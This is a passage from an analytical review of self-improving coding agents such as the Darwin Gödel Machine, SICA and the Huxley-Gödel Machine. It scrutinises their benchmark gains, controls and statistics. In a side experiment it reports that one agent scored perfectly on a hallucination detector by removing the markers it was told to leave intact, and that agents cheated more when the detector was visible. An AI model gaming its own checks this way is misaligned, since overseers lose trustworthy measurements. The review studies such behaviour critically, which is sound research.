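5. A working child attempts 50 more tasks. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140, for 200 in all. On Polyglot, a child needs over 40% on the first 10 tasks to reach the set of 50, and testing ends there.
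6. The child joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

The odds in step 1 come from a weight for each agent:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks that agent $i$ solves, and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times the 0.047 of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine such children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the system is about equally likely to pick either agent.

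Because $n_i$ leaves out broken children, an agent whose children are all broken keeps its full weight, while one that reliably produces working children loses weight. The formula therefore favours agents with good coding scores, but not agents that are good at making successors. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chooses parents by the results of their descendants.

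The paper is inconsistent about step 2. Its main text describes a parent that analyses its own logs and proposes the next feature, but an appendix says that o1 does this, following a human-written prompt. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available, and they see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent do this itself.

The prompt contains the parent's code, its failed attempt, the benchmark's hidden tests, and instructions to propose a feature that would help with any project. It also includes design advice, such as keeping tools general and avoiding loops that might never end. Because the prompt includes the hidden tests, o1 could suggest features tailored to them. Zhang and colleagues looked through the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this, and the edits they print are general.

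### What the agents could not edit

The model weights, o1's prompt, the formula for choosing parents, the archive rules and the benchmark all stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues cite limited computing power as the reason for fixing the search process, since testing one change to it could require a whole new search.

*Hyperagents*, which shares two authors with the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, identifies the o1 step as a bottleneck. An agent can get better at carrying out o1's requests but can't control how o1 chooses them. The paper's successor system made this step editable. In five Polyglot runs with the same settings and number of iterations, its median score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50-task set and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine had gained about as much, so the fixed step did not visibly limit improvement in coding, at least over 80 iterations.

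A side experiment illustrates the danger of letting agents edit how they are measured. When its context was very long, Claude sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and its result instead of calling the tool. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 iterations on this problem, with a score from 0 to 2 based on three tasks. Their detector put special markers in the record of every real tool call, then checked whether the model's own text contained them.

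One agent reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits by removing the markers, which it had been instructed to leave alone. Another scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting imaginary tool calls from the output. The detection code was hidden from the agents during self-editing, and they cheated more often when it was visible to them.

### Results after 80 iterations

On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, where o3-mini attempted the tasks and Claude still made the edits, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50-task set and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark of 225 tasks.

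The gain shrank from 24 points on the small set to 16.5 on the full one because the search had picked its winner by its score on the small set, which was partly luck. The winner's 30.7% on the full set is 69 of 225 tasks. If it again solved 19 of the 50 tasks in the small set, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%. By the same reasoning, the starting agent solved 14.3% of those 175. The improvement on these tasks, almost none of which were used in the search, is more than three standard errors, so it is real.

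SWE-bench has no equivalent check, because Zhang and colleagues don't report the best agent's score on the 300 tasks they left out. According to their task list, the 200 tasks they used come from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects: 153 from the web framework Django, 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy. The first 60 tasks, which determined most agents' scores, are all from Django and Sphinx.

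### Two of its edits

Six successive edits produced the best SWE-bench agent. The most important was probably the third, which replaced the command for overwriting a whole file with one called `str_replace`. The agent supplies a piece of old text and its replacement, and the tool makes the change only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. If two functions contain the line `return total`, the edit fails unless the agent includes enough surrounding code to identify one of them. Agent 24, which introduced this tool, scored 40.5%, and many later agents descended from it.

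Agent 6 had tried to solve the same problem with a more complicated tool that had separate modes for editing lines and smaller pieces of text, and it scored 23.3%. Zhang and colleagues use the two agents to argue that a branching search can try a good idea again after a bad implementation. The comparison is confounded because agent 24's parent, unlike agent 6's, could already view selected lines of a file.

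o1 designed `str_replace`. Its request named the command and the old and new text, and required the old text to be unique. (The paper seems to have swapped the two agents' requests, since each matches the other agent's code.) The agent wrote the code and tests for it.

The fifth edit made the agent produce up to three solutions to each problem, run the project's existing tests on each, and keep the best, using another model call to break ties. The sixth edit gave the agent its earlier attempts and their test results each time it made a new attempt.

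Trying three times is sensible, but it uses more computation on each task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their better agents cost more to run than the starting agent, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. Testing the starting agent with three attempts and the same method of choosing among them would have shown how much of the rise came from this edit alone.

### The four versions of the search

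Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

In the fixed-improver version, the starting agent makes every edit to every agent. The other four systems lack this frozen-improver control. The version without an archive always edits the latest working agent. The greedy version always edits the best one, as SICA does.

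Self-editing without the archive finished only three points above the starting agent on SWE-bench and level with it on Polyglot. The archive with a fixed improver did about as well as self-editing with a greedy choice of parent. The full system beat both by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 to 10 points on Polyglot.

Whether these gaps could be noise depends on the number of tasks. Scores of 39.0% and 23.0% are possible on 200 tasks but not on 60, so the SWE-bench comparison probably used all 200, though the greedy version's 39.7% is not possible on either. On 200 tasks, the 11-point lead over the fixed improver is 2.2 standard errors, so scoring noise alone would rarely produce it. On Polyglot's 50 tasks, the 10-point lead is only about one standard error.

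Results can also vary between whole runs. Each version was run only once for the published SWE-bench figures, so one lucky early edit could have decided the result. For Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times and report a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With 50 tasks, the only scores that match those figures are 38%, 42% and 42%. The published 38.0% was probably the lowest of the three, which is reassuring because researchers more often publish their best run.

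These repeats also strengthen the Polyglot comparison. If fixed-improver runs vary as little as runs of the full system, the fixed improver's 28.0% is nearly five standard errors below the full system's mean. That exceeds the 4.3 needed for significance at the usual 5% level with only three runs to estimate the variation. The full system's results vary less than the scoring noise on 50 tasks would suggest because each run's result is the highest of many scores, and a maximum varies less than a single score.

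The weak point is the assumption about the fixed improver, which nobody checked with a repeat run. A repeat on Polyglot would have been cheap. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $5, so testing all 80 agents in a run would cost at most $400, plus the Claude fees for the edits.

The versions also had unequal budgets, though they ran for the same number of iterations. On SWE-bench, the full system cost $22,000, while the fixed-improver version and the one without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues defend the expense by arguing that a method that keeps improving is preferable to a cheaper one that stalls. The fixed improver's gains did taper off quickly, so doubling its iterations might not have helped much, but an equal-budget run would have settled the question.

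The full system cost more partly because more of its new agents worked. Of its 80 new agents, 41 (51.3%) could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 (32.5%) in each of the two cheaper versions. Each working agent went on to the larger and more expensive tests.

This success rate is also the most direct evidence that the improver got better, because it depends on how well parents edit code. The full system and the fixed improver differ by about 2.4 standard errors. But the fixed improver had to rewrite whole files, which grew as the agents gained features, so the switch to `str_replace` could explain all of the difference, and perhaps the 11 points on SWE-bench too. A run with the improver frozen at agent 24 would test this.

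### An archive that its agents don't read

Zhang and colleagues say the archive preserves "stepping stones", agents that score poorly but have valuable descendants. Their example is the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, in which the score fell below the parent's at iterations 4 and 56 before rising to a new high. A greedy search would probably have abandoned both branches. But the standard error on 60 tasks is five or six points for agents at these levels, so either dip might have been noise rather than a real decline.

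The improver makes little use of the archive's contents. Each request in the Darwin Gödel Machine is based on one failure by one parent, whereas SICA's agents can read about every earlier version. According to Liu and colleagues, the archive serves "only as a leaderboard for sampling". If an agent keeps failing a problem that an agent on another branch has solved, it has no way to find out how the other agent solved it.

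*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades et al., 2026) tested a remedy. Its system edits two agents at a time, and each sees the other's past edits, logs and results. The paper compared this system with its own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search. Both used newer Claude models and produced the same number of agents. The group system reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, while the Darwin Gödel Machine version reached 56.7% and 68.3%. Sharing experience is the most likely reason, but the two systems also choose parents differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

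The tree search's results are the closest thing to an outside replication. The search started at 20.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 38.2% on Polyglot and improved substantially on both. However, Weng and colleagues switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Sonnet 4.5 partway through each run. The improvement reflects both better scaffolds and a better model, so it can't confirm the size of the original gains.

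### The claim of self-acceleration

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their results bring researchers "one step closer to self-accelerating, self-improving AI systems". If the run had been accelerating, later iterations would have gained more than earlier ones, or at least as much even though the remaining tasks were harder.

Improvement slowed instead. If the agents are numbered in order of creation, agent 24 appeared at iteration 24. By then, the best score had risen from 20.0% to at least 40.5%, or about 0.85 points per iteration. The remaining 56 iterations added at most 9.5 points, or 0.17 per iteration, a fifth of the earlier rate. The slowdown was probably greater relative to cost, because the later agents made more model calls per task.

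The improver may have kept getting better despite the slowdown, since the remaining tasks were presumably harder and some have faulty tests. But the curve isn't evidence of acceleration, and neither is the lead over the fixed improver, which one early improvement to the editing tool could explain.

The paper also calls the increase in performance "continuous", which describes the best score so far better than it describes individual agents. Nearly half of the new agents in the SWE-bench run could no longer edit code.

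### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from each run with other models and on the other benchmark, without evolving it any further:

| Evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
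| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The SWE-bench agent did well on all three of its tests. It gained more over the starting agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model it had evolved with, partly because the starting agent scored a point lower with the newer model. With o3-mini, the gain was 10 points, or about 2.2 standard errors. On Polyglot, the agent scored almost as high as the one that had evolved there, although it had never seen a Polyglot task.

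The Polyglot agent gained 1.3 and 1.2 points with the two Claude models, each equal to about three tasks out of 225. The standard error is about 4.4 points, so these results are as consistent with a small loss as with a small gain. Its 4.5-point gain on SWE-bench could also be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from both sets of model tests that the improvements "generalize across FMs" (foundation models). This is a fair summary for the SWE-bench agent, but the evidence for the Polyglot agent points the other way. The starting scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored 32.0%, higher than the evolved scaffold's 30.7% with o3-mini. Much of the gain on Polyglot may have come from fixing difficulties that o3-mini, but not Claude, had with the starting scaffold.

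This also makes the Polyglot comparison with the fixed improver harder to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made every edit in that run, so the improver was Claude plus the scaffold. If the evolved scaffold barely helped Claude solve coding tasks, it may have barely helped Claude edit agents. The full system's lead on Polyglot would then need another explanation, such as luck in a single run of the control.

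The agent's improvements transferred better between programming languages. A version evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks performed about as well on the other languages as the version evolved on all of them, and far better than the starting agent.

Outside coding, the system needed human help. *Hyperagents* reports five runs of the original Darwin Gödel Machine on two new tasks, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and writing the reward functions that train a simulated robot. Its median score on each task was 0. The medians rose to 0.59 and 0.35 after the researchers made its instructions for proposing changes specific to each task.

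The zeros on the first job make the failure look worse than it was, because the starting agent's answers were in the wrong format and scored nothing regardless of its judgement. An effective improver should still have been able to fix the format. When the researchers used agents from the customised runs as improvers for a third job, grading mathematics, the median gain after 50 iterations was again 0.

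### Grades

| Condition | Grade | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-level change | Partly met | Edits changed the improver's tools and workflow, while o1's prompt and the choice of parents stayed fixed |
| Persistence | Met | Descendants kept earlier edits and used them both on benchmark tasks and on their own code |
| Generality | Partly met | The SWE-bench agent improved with two other models and on Polyglot, but the Polyglot agent's gains did not clearly transfer |
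| Autonomy | Partly met | The system chose its edits and fixed rules chose what to keep, but people set the aim |
| Sustained returns | Partly met | The full system beat a fixed improver on both benchmarks, with no sign of acceleration |

The first grade is the lower of the two considered, but it is a close call because one edit makes the agent attempt each problem three times. The same code handles benchmark tasks and self-edits, so an agent with this feature presumably also drafts up to three versions of its next self-edit and picks one. STOP earned "met" for changes of that kind. Here, though, the choice is among drafts of a single child, and the agents could not change the main search, which decides which agent becomes a parent and what request it gets. Only one more edit followed in the best agent's lineage, and the paper does not report whether the extra drafts improved it.

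The SWE-bench run alone would justify a score of "met" for generality. But the Polyglot run, which used the same method, produced an agent whose gains on tasks not used in that run may depend on one model, so the method can't be relied on to produce general improvements.

Zhang and colleagues describe the process as "fully autonomous self-improvement without human intervention". This is accurate about the run itself, since nobody approved individual edits. But people chose the benchmarks and wrote the design advice in o1's prompt, and the results outside coding suggest that the prompt's wording matters a great deal.

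This is the best control for sustained returns among the five systems, since the two versions differ only in which agent makes the edits. It still doesn't isolate the improver as a swap test would. That test would be unusually easy to set up here because the requests come from o1. An experimenter could give the starting agent and a late agent the same list of changes to make to the starting agent's code.

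## Whether a better coder is a better self-modifier

SICA always edits the agent with the highest utility, and the Darwin Gödel Machine gives high scorers better odds of becoming parents. Both searches select agents for their performance on benchmark tasks, although they need agents that are good at rewriting agents. They rely on the inference that an agent that solves more programming tasks should also write better versions of itself, because changing an agent's code is a programming job. Zhang and colleagues introduce this as an assumption, but elsewhere they write that a better task score in their system "directly reflects an increase in self-improvement ability".

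### What the inference needs

| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A higher score comes from better coding | The gain disappears on fresh tasks |
| Benchmark tasks and self-edits need the same skills | Higher scorers write no better successors than lower scorers |
| Progress depends mainly on carrying out changes well, not on choosing them well | Agents carry out every request correctly, but their successors don't improve |
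| The agent that takes the test also makes the edits | Different models do the two jobs |

A self-edit resembles a benchmark task in that the agent has to find the right file, change it without breaking anything else, and run tests. But a SWE-bench task describes a fault, and hidden tests check whether the agent fixed it. When an agent adds a tool to itself, the tool can work as intended and still make the agent worse, and nobody finds out until the next round of benchmarks. Choosing a useful tool may also require a kind of judgement that fixing reported bugs doesn't.

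In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 chooses each change and the agent only implements it, so the agent's self-edits look much like benchmark tasks. The inference from better coding to better self-modification is therefore more plausible there than for SICA, whose agents must also choose their own improvements.

A swap test between agents with different coding scores would check the inference directly. Neither team ran one.

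### How many new agents can still edit code

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. This percentage comes closer than a benchmark score to measuring how well an agent modifies itself, since a parent agent that fixes many Django bugs but keeps breaking its own code would still do well on the benchmark.

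In the version without an archive, agents also edited themselves, but only 32.5% of their successors worked, the same share as with the fixed improver. These agents had barely improved as coders, finishing at 23.0%. This fits the inference, since the success rate was higher only in the run where self-editing agents became much better coders. But Zhang and colleagues report these rates for only one run of each version.

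Keeping basic editing ability is an easy test. A parent that changed only a comment would pass every time, so a higher pass rate could mean that the edits were more skilful or just more cautious. The rate also doesn't measure how much better the successors were.

The 80 new agents in a run are not independent trials, because agents in one lineage inherit the same tools and faults. One good editing tool can help dozens of descendants, and one fragile file can break many children of the same parent. The rule for choosing parents makes such clusters of failures more likely, because broken children don't reduce an agent's chance of being chosen again.

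If each parent has $m$ children and the outcomes of siblings have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the success rate is larger than for independent trials by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If each parent has eight children and the correlation is 0.2, both numbers invented for illustration, the factor is 2.4. The 80 agents then count as about 33 independent ones, and the gap between the two rates falls from 2.4 standard errors to about 1.6. This correction still treats different parents as independent, although most of them may share one early improvement, and only repeated runs would account for that.

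Zhang and colleagues promised to publish their full logs and the lineage of every edit. Researchers could use these to check whether parent agents with higher coding scores had more working children, and whether those children improved more.

### One model edits and another takes the test

On Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the edits but o3-mini attempted the tasks. The evolved scaffold raised Claude's own score on these tasks by only 1.3 points, well within the noise. If coding scores tracked skill at self-modification, Claude should have become hardly any better at modifying itself. Yet the full system finished 10 points ahead of the version with a fixed improver.

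If that lead was luck, the Polyglot run is no evidence for self-editing, but if it was real, the improver gained something that its Polyglot score didn't reflect. This may have been skill at changing several files at once, since most Polyglot tasks involve only one. Either way, the run doesn't support using Polyglot scores to pick improvers. The SWE-bench run avoids this problem because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did both jobs.

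### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang and colleagues, whose Huxley-Gödel Machine first appeared in October 2025, argue that a coding score is a poor guide to which agent a search should edit next. They propose judging an agent by its descendants instead. An agent and all its descendants form a clade, a term from biology. The agent's clade-metaproductivity (CMP) is the expected score of the best agent in its clade at the end of the search:

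$$CMP(a) = E\left[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\right]$$

$C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ in the finished tree, $U(a')$ is the share of tasks that agent $a'$ solves, and $E$ averages over the ways the rest of the search might go.

Wang and colleagues prove that a search with access to the true CMP could reproduce the choices of a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that finding proofs uses no resources, and that each self-edit uses one unit of a fixed budget. These assumptions remove much of what made the original machine hard to build, since it had to account for the time it spent searching for proofs. The theorem also applies only to the true CMP, which no real search has access to.

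The system estimates CMP by pooling the test results of the whole clade:

$$\widehat{CMP}(a) = \frac{\sum_{a' \in C(a)} n_{pass}(a')}{\sum_{a' \in C(a)} \left(n_{pass}(a') + n_{fail}(a')\right)}$$

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its two children pass 27 and 24. Agent B passes 24, but its children pass 30 and 33. A scores higher than B, but A's clade has passed 45% of its tests and B's clade 48%, so B looks like the better parent. The system then draws a random plausible pass rate for each clade, based on the clade's results so far, and edits the agent whose clade has the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so it can still draw the highest one.

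The Huxley-Gödel Machine also tests agents one task at a time and creates a new agent only when the number of agents is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of tests run so far. After 800 tests, it can have about 55 agents, with an average of 15 tests each. The Darwin Gödel Machine runs 60 tests on almost every working SWE-bench agent.

### The correlations with later success

Wang and colleagues tested each guide by going back over the search trees and comparing each agent's predicted value with the best score among its descendants. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine use the agent's own benchmark score as the prediction. For the pooled estimate, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant, so that the prediction didn't include the score it was tested against.

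| Guide | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Pooled clade results (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The weighted correlations count agents with more test results more heavily. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is a mismatch between coding performance and the potential for self-improvement.

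However, there is little data behind these correlations. SICA's SWE-bench search broke down after testing about six agents, of which at most five could have had tested descendants. With five data points, a correlation of 0.44 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.95. The points are also not independent, because one outstanding agent can be the best descendant of all its ancestors. The pooled estimate also appears unstable, since it changes substantially when weighted.

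Measurement error alone can make a strong relationship look weak. If it causes half of the variation in both the agents' scores and their best descendants' scores, a perfect relationship will appear as a correlation of 0.5. That much error is plausible here, since a score on 60 tasks has a standard error of up to six points and the best agents in these two SWE-bench searches scored only 10 to 13 points higher than the first agent in each. The correlations are decent evidence that a single noisy score is a poor guide for a search, but they can't show that coding and self-editing are different skills.

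Pooling helps partly because it uses more test results. Relatives also share code, so their scores would resemble each other even if a human programmer had made all the edits. Because a clade's score therefore partly reflects the ability its first agent started with, CMP is a good target for a search but a poor measure of how well an agent makes improvements. If an agent solves 50% of its tasks and all its children are exact copies, its clade would score about 50%, higher than agent B's clade in the example above, although the agent has improved nothing. Measuring the ability to improve agents would require subtracting each agent's starting score, or giving different improvers the same agent to work on.

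### What the Huxley-Gödel Machine achieved

On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 40.0% to 56.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% from the same starting agent. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 20.3% to 30.5%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 27.1%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours on SWE-bench and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 1,231 and 2,385 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Wang and colleagues spent about $5,000 on their experiments with all three methods, compared with $22,000 for the original Darwin Gödel Machine run.

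The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks on each benchmark, far too few to show that one search is better. The time saving is large, but some of it comes from a scheduler that starts a new job as soon as a processor is free, which would help any search.

A longer run with GPT-5 mini used 8,000 evaluations on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, and the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On the 207 problems from a related set, SWE-bench Lite, that the search had not used, the final agent scored 40.1% and its human-written ancestor 34.8%. The gain is 11 problems, or about one standard error if the scores are independent. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, scored 39.6% with the same model, one problem fewer than the final agent. The claim of "human-level" agent design relies on close results like this one.

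All these scores measure finished agents. Wang and colleagues report no frozen-improver control, and on both benchmarks they used a stronger model for editing than for solving tasks, as in the original Polyglot run.

One of the edits they found did change the improver, making an agent carry out several rounds of self-modification in response to a single instruction. They suggest this could lead to further levels of meta-improvement but don't measure whether the edit produced better successors.

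### Better evidence for the same editor

An improver can also succeed more often because it has better information. Liu and colleagues make this explicit in the theory behind their Mendel Gödel Machine, which shows an agent two records of past attempts instead of one. In their model, the chance that an edit fixes a fault is

$$p_f = s \cdot q$$

where $q$ is the chance that the editor picks a part of the agent that is really faulty, and $s$ is the chance that it then repairs it. Suppose a failed task depends on four parts, one of them faulty, and the editor has a 60% chance of repairing a fault it has found. Picking a part at random gives it a 15% chance of success. If a second failure has the same cause and shares only two of those parts, the chance rises to 30%.

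The editor's skill, $s$, is the same in both cases. The comparison helps by leaving fewer places to look, "not by making the editor intrinsically stronger," as Liu and colleagues put it. Their simulations assume this advantage rather than measure it in real agents, but the distinction between a stronger editor and a narrower search matters whenever a later improver has a longer history to read, as in Gödel Agent.

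A repair test by Weng and colleagues also mixes skill with information. They put a bug into an agent and counted the iterations it needed to fix itself. Over five trials, their Group-Evolving Agents averaged 1.4 iterations, compared with 5.0 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. But the group system paired each broken agent with a working one whose experience it could use, and the Darwin Gödel Machine agents had no such help. The result therefore shows the value of a working example but doesn't compare the two systems' editing skill. Giving an early and a late agent the same bug and the same information would make this a good test of self-modification.

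Weng and colleagues also suggest that their system gets better at improving itself as the archive becomes more diverse, citing faster gains in the middle and later stages. But they switched to a stronger model partway through each run, so the later gains can't establish that the scaffold became a better improver.

### Making the modification procedure editable

Outside coding, a higher task score is little evidence that an agent has become better at modifying itself. *Hyperagents* gives the example of an agent that learns to write better poetry, which would not obviously make it better at editing its own code. The system in that paper therefore lets an agent rewrite the procedure that produces its edits. The first meta agent receives the location of the code, the earlier results and the number of iterations left.

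The researchers ran the system on paper review and robot rewards at once, the two tasks for which the original Darwin Gödel Machine had needed human help. They compared it with a version in which the first meta agent made every edit. The scores are medians of five runs on test tasks:

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Editable meta agent | 0.710 | 0.372 |
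| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Editable meta agent, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

This frozen-improver control clearly favours self-editing, but the starting agent's formatting fault exaggerates the difference. If an agent got no paper reviews right in the first small test, the system skipped the full set for both tasks and scored the rest as zero. A fixed meta agent that never repaired the format would therefore also lose information about the robot task.

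To measure the improver itself, the researchers froze each meta agent and recorded its improvement@50, the gain it could produce within 50 new versions of the task agent. The job was grading olympiad-level mathematics, which none of the meta agents had worked on before:

| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median improvement@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
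| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Comparing the first and third rows amounts to a swap test, because an early and a late improver start from the same task agent and produce the same number of versions. This comparison is the best evidence here that a self-editing system with a frozen model can become better at improving agents, and that the ability transfers to another subject. Each set has only five runs, but the two intervals are far apart.

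The starting task agent again scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so much of the gain may come from fixing the format. The wide interval for transferring only the task agent suggests that even the original meta agent could sometimes reach a good score from a different starting point. Still, 0.63 is close to the 0.67 scored by a human-designed grader for the benchmark, so the transferred meta agents probably did more than correct the format.

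Some of their edits suggest how. One hyperagent added a tracker that compares recent scores with older ones, and it kept written notes on what to try next. Both would be useful in almost any subject. In one note, it wrote that the paper reviewer from generation 55 was accurate but too harsh, while the one from generation 64 was more balanced, and it proposed combining them. In another, it wrote that a later change had made the reviewer accept 94% of papers, and the next edit was an attempt to correct this.

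There is less evidence that the gains compound. When the system kept editing itself for 200 iterations on mathematics grading, it reached 0.640 starting from the transferred agents and 0.610 starting from the original one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred agents therefore gave it a head start, but not a clearly higher final score. They had already reached 0.630 in 50 iterations without being able to edit themselves, so allowing self-editing and running four times as many iterations added only 0.010. Higher scores were possible, since a run that started from the human-designed grader reached 0.700.

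### Reading the earlier systems again

These results don't settle whether SICA became a better improver. Its grade for sustained returns remains "not tested", and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's correlations are another reason not to assume that SICA's best-scoring agent is its best editor. The Darwin Gödel Machine's grade of "partly met" now depends mainly on the SWE-bench run, where the same model did the coding tasks and the self-modification, and the editing-ability rate points in the same direction as the final score. *Hyperagents* makes it more plausible that such a search can produce better improvers, but it tested a different improvement procedure, and its swap test did not use coding tasks.

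The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) does slightly better here than before. Zhang and colleagues object that the scores used by STOP and Gödel Agent don't always match the skills that self-improvement requires. The objection is fair for Gödel Agent, which can raise its score by answering mathematics questions better. But STOP scores an improver by the programs it improves. That measure is still indirect, but it is closer to the skill of self-improvement than fixing bugs in Django is.

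*Hyperagents* also suggests that a search may not need a coding score to find better improvers. Its archive favoured agents that reviewed papers and trained robots well, yet the meta agents also improved. This could happen indirectly, because an agent with a good improver tends to have high-scoring descendants, which the search selects. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine could benefit in the same way, but such selection needs many generations. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent was only six edits from the starting agent.

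## How much of the gain came from a weak starting agent

SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled their scores on SWE-bench Verified, but both started far below what their model could already do. Both systems ran mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 17% of the tasks with SICA's starting agent and 20% with the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Anthropic, which makes the model, reported 49% for the same version in an agent with a prompt and two tools.

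The rise from 20% to 49% recovers ability the model had already shown elsewhere. Only a score well above 49% would suggest that self-editing got more out of the model than a simple human-written scaffold does.

### What a missing edit tool costs

Both seed agents could overwrite a file but had no tool for changing part of one. Suppose a fix changes one line of a 1,000-line file of about 10,000 tokens. At 60 tokens a second, the model needs nearly three minutes to rewrite the file and may introduce a mistake in any of the other 999 lines. With a string-replacement tool, it writes only the old line and the new one, which takes a second or two.

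SICA's seed agent had five minutes per problem, so two rewrites of such a file would have used up its time even if the model knew the fix. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the timeout, and to a lesser degree the cost limit, may have made the initial scores lower than one would expect from the model, especially on SWE-bench. They add that much of the early improvement came from faster file editing and lower costs, which SWE-bench scores don't usually reflect to the same degree. Some of SICA's gain is therefore on bugs that the seed agent could have fixed with more time. Running the seed agent with a longer time limit would have shown how many.

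Both seed agents could also edit part of a file with shell commands, but these are awkward for a model to use. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Live-SWE-agent* that `sed`, a standard editing command, reports success even when the text it was supposed to replace isn't there, so the model may carry on as if it had made the change.

Zhang and colleagues kept the Darwin Gödel Machine's seed "intentionally lightweight" so that any self-improvement would be easy to see. This is reasonable, since a search that starts near the best possible score has little room to improve, but it also makes the size of the gain depend heavily on what they left out. The run's most important edit was probably `str_replace`, which works the same way as Anthropic's edit tool. Anthropic's developers had tried several ways of specifying edits and found this one the most reliable.

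### The same models in simple human-written agents

Anthropic's agent has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files. Its prompt includes a suggested approach, but the model chooses the order of steps. It works until it decides it has finished or reaches the 200,000-token context limit. Many successful runs took hundreds of turns.

Anthropic reported 62.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, an outside summary of the company's figures, gives 63.7% on 489 of the 500 tasks. The two figures agree if the other 11 tasks count as failures.

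A third comparison comes from the Huxley-Gödel Machine's long run with GPT-5 mini. The human-written agent for this model is mini-SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold of about 100 lines whose only tool is the shell. Xia and colleagues quote its score as 59.8%.

| System and model | Seed agent | After self-editing | Simple human-written agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 53% | 49% |
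| Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 49% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, moved to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, GPT-5 mini | 53.2% | 61.4% | 59.8% |

If $s_{ref}$ is the score of the simple agent, the total gain splits into two parts:

$$s_{final} - s_{seed} = (s_{ref} - s_{seed}) + (s_{final} - s_{ref})$$

The first bracket is how far the starting agent scored below existing performance, and the second is how far the edited agent scored above it. For the Darwin Gödel Machine with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 29 of the 30 points gained brought the agent up to existing performance, and 1 point went beyond it. For SICA, 32 of the 36 points were catching up and 4 went beyond. In all four rows, the edited agent's score is within one standard error of the simple agent's.

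These splits are rough because the agents took different tests:

- **Tasks.** Anthropic used the whole benchmark for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SICA's score comes from 50 random tasks, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's from 200 tasks in three projects, which may be easier or harder than average.
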